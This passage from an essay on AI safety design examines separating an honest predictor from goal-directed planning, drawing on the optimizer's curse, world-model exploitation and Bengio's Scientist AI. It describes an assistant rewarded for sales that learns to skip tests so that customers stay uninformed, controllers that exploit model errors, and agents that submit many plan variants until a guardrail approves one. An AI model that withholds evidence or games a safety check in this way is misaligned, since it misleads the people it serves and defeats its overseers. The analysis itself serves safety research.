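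A goal can therefore affect a system's beliefs without interfering with how it updates them. Suppose the shop's predictor gives a phone a 0.3 probability of having 5G, and customers buy whenever they hear a probability of at least 0.25. If the assistant quotes 0.3, every customer buys. It could test the phone first, but there is a 70% chance the test would show that the phone has no 5G, and then no one would buy. An assistant rewarded for sales will therefore learn not to test. Every probability it quotes is honest, but because of the sales goal, customers don't find out whether the phone has 5G.

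Under Bayes' rule, the assistant can't expect to raise the predictor's estimate by choosing which tests to run, as long as the predictor sees every result and updates correctly. For example, if the predictor gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and a test would settle whether it is true, the average estimate after the test is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before. The assistant can only choose what the predictor doesn't learn. If it can also hide unfavourable results, the predictor will become too optimistic unless it allows for the hiding.

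### How a search finds the predictor's mistakes

Suppose a planner uses the predictor to estimate the value of 1,000 plans and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. On average, the chosen plan has a predicted value of about 4.6 but a true value of about 2.3. This gap arises because a plan is more likely to be chosen if its error is large and positive, even though the predictor isn't biased towards any plan.

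*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people should expect this disappointment whenever they take uncertain estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one, even if the estimates are unbiased. It can happen even if the planner has no bad intentions and the predictor was never trained on reward.

Their remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In this example, half of the variation in the estimates comes from error, so the best adjustment is to halve each one. The top plan then has an estimated value of 2.3 and is worth 2.3 on average. A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior would already have made this adjustment, so if its prior was right, choosing the plan with the highest estimate would cause no disappointment on average.

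Real predictors only approximate the posterior, and their errors are usually larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans are unlike anything in the predictor's data and its errors for them are three times as large.

| Plans | Standard deviation of the errors | Average estimate for the top plan | Average true value of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar plans | 1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
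| 100 unfamiliar plans | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

A planner that uses the raw estimates will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan and get 0.8, when it could have had 2.3. Halving every estimate wouldn't help, because the ranking would stay the same. The predictor has to identify its unreliable estimates and reduce those more.

Companies face the same problem when they test many changes to a product and launch the ones that seem to work best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction developed at Meta that adjusts each experiment's result by an amount that depends on the experiment's characteristics. In simulations and on Meta's experiments, it reduced bias more than existing methods did.

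Correcting the estimates can make the predictor's design depend on goals again. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants, such as an accurate value for the chosen option or the smallest loss from choosing the wrong one. A designer can avoid this by having the predictor report a full distribution for each plan and leaving the correction to the planner.

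### Exploiting a learned world model

Planning inside a learned world model has the same weakness, and reinforcement learning makes the search much more thorough. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained a controller entirely inside the model. In some runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. These movements exploited errors in the model and did not work in the real game.

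They made the model's predictions more random so that the controller couldn't rely on any particular error. At the lowest randomness setting, whatever the controller did, the model's monsters failed to fire. The controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. At a much higher setting, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. Raising the randomness further made the controller perform worse.

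Later methods limit how much the planner relies on the model. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues proposed that agents simulate only short sequences, each starting from a situation they had encountered, so that errors have less time to build up. MOPO, a 2020 method by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. In the example with 1,000 plans, a large enough penalty would make the planner choose a familiar plan.

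Such a penalty belongs in the planner, because training the predictor to underrate unfamiliar plans would make its probabilities inaccurate. The penalty also discourages probing, so an agent that avoids everything uncertain can fail to learn what untried plans would do, like the shop that never learns how its supplier reacts. Trying an overrated plan and recording the result would correct the predictor, but this is acceptable only if the shop can recover from the failure.

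### A capable policy has its own world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices alone. This result counts against designs that leave all knowledge of the world to the predictor and give the agent a simple policy.

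Their method offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, a shop could give an agent a choice of two goals for the next 100 customers who receive an offer: at most k of them buy, or more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals, and a competent agent usually chooses the likelier one. If it switches from the second goal to the first as k rises past about 30, it is acting as if each customer has about a 0.3 probability of buying.

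For an environment with transition probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here n is the number of successive subgoals the agent can handle. An agent with failure rate δ always achieves at least 1 − δ times the best possible success rate. For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the recovered probability is within about seven percentage points of the true one. With n = 10,001 instead, it would be within about 0.7 points.

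The proof requires a finite environment that the agent observes fully. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models that were accurate on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't observe everything, and requires them to achieve far fewer goals.

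*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits what the theorem implies about real agents. It proves that a suboptimal fixed policy must perform far below optimal on some sufficiently long goals, so no realistic agent meets a uniform standard on every goal. A realistic agent's model needs to be accurate only for the parts of the environment the agent has mastered. An online shopping agent, for example, may need to know what happens at the login page and the checkout, but have a wrong model of everything else.

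These results imply that a capable policy trained on reward will contain a second world model, even if a carefully protected predictor sits beside it. Auditing the predictor then reveals little about the estimates that determine what the agent does. The problem doesn't arise if the policy is only a procedure for querying the predictor, because the knowledge the theorem requires can stay in the predictor.

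The theorem also provides a possible check. Richens and colleagues suggest recovering the world models of capable agents to make them safer, and a supervisor could compare the recovered probabilities with the predictor's. However, the theorem shows only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also offers no assurance about an assistant that has learned only to please customers, because agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model. Richens and colleagues constructed one such agent that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be recovered from its choices.

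### Choosing what to think about

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, gives a reason to expect beliefs and actions to be learned separately, and another why the separation can't be complete. His argument starts from credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a system deserve credit for a result.

Credit assignment is easy for predictions. When the shop's predictor gives a 0.3 probability of a sale and the customer buys, the outcome shows that a higher probability would have scored better. Credit assignment is harder for actions, because the shop doesn't see what another offer would have achieved, and the sale may have resulted from something it did a month earlier. A learned model can estimate what the other offers would have achieved. Demski therefore expected that an agent learning to act would need a protected predictor, trained on accuracy, to guide the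 training of its policy.

Policy-gradient methods learn without predicting what other actions would have done. As Demski came to accept, this makes them a counterexample to the claim that an agent needs a separate predictor to learn. However, their estimates are noisy, and they work best when similar situations recur many times. A separate predictor therefore seems to make learning more efficient without being strictly necessary.

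The second part of the argument is a bigger problem for separation. A system with limited computing power can't consider everything, so it has to choose which questions to work on and for how long. Sensible choices depend on its goals. A shop, for example, has little use for precise beliefs about the history of telephones. But if the goal-directed part chooses what the predictor works on, it can also bias the predictor's conclusions. A planner rewarded for sales might have the predictor examine every reason to think that a phone has 5G and none of the reasons to doubt it.

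Blocking gradients wouldn't prevent this, because the bias enters through the choice of what to compute. Scientist AI has a similar weak point if its Explainer proposes one-sided considerations, because the predictor can't take into account arguments that were never proposed, even though it can give little weight to bad ones.

One possible defence is to give the predictor information about how the planner chooses questions. If this shows that the planner requested only favourable evidence, the predictor can discount that evidence, just as people discount a salesperson's list of advantages. Demski thought that guaranteeing this transparency would help. The defence is weaker if the planner is more capable than the predictor or can tamper with the predictor's inputs. It also can't restore the missing evidence, so the predictor's estimate may be unbiased but less precise than it would have been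 with that evidence.

### Tools, agents and audited code

Some researchers have proposed avoiding these problems by not building agents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route while a person does the driving. Such a system might compare many plans without carrying any out.

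The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that tools would lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. An agent that trades, negotiates or runs a server can act immediately, while a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice. Gwern also argued that agents would become better at thinking, because they can learn which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time. Demski's point about attention supports this second argument, since choosing what to think about is a kind of action.

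A human decision-maker also removes less risk than the tool proposal suggests. If a tool searches 1,000 plans and displays the one it rates highest, a person who follows its advice gets a plan with an estimated value of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3, just as an agent would. The person can reject a plan that looks dangerous, but can't easily tell that the estimate is too high.

The market has so far favoured agents, and Bengio accepts that people want them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he said that an honest predictor can become an agent if software queries it in the right way. For each possible action, the software would request an estimate of how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. It could then use these estimates to choose an action. The later paper by Bengio and colleagues states the principle more generally, placing any agency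 the system needs in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code" around the predictor.

This answers part of Gwern's objection. The system can act without waiting for a person, and auditors can read the code to see its goal, how much risk it accepts and how many plans it compares. Reward never has to change the predictor's weights. The code could also set how much computing time each question gets, so that auditors could check the allocation for bias.

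An agent can be unsafe even if its code is readable. If the agent compares 1,000 plans, it will tend to choose ones for which the predictor overestimates the chance of success or underestimates the harm. The code can compensate with wider safety margins, but only if the predictor can accurately estimate the size of its own errors. Bengio told Wiblin that he had extended the mathematical argument for the predictor to agents, but the safety bound published in July doesn't cover agents.

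Using the predictor as a guardrail for another company's agent exposes the predictor to a more persistent search for its errors. If it wrongly approves one in 1,000 versions of a harmful plan, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The guardrail's software should therefore count rejected attempts and stop the agent after a few.

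Efforts to make the agent faster may also weaken the separation. Querying the predictor about every possible action is slow, so developers will be tempted to train a faster policy to copy the system's choices, and then to improve that policy with reward. If the policy becomes capable across many goals, it will have its own world model, and the audited code will no longer determine what the agent does. Developers could keep the slower system as a check and investigate cases where it and the policy choose different actions.
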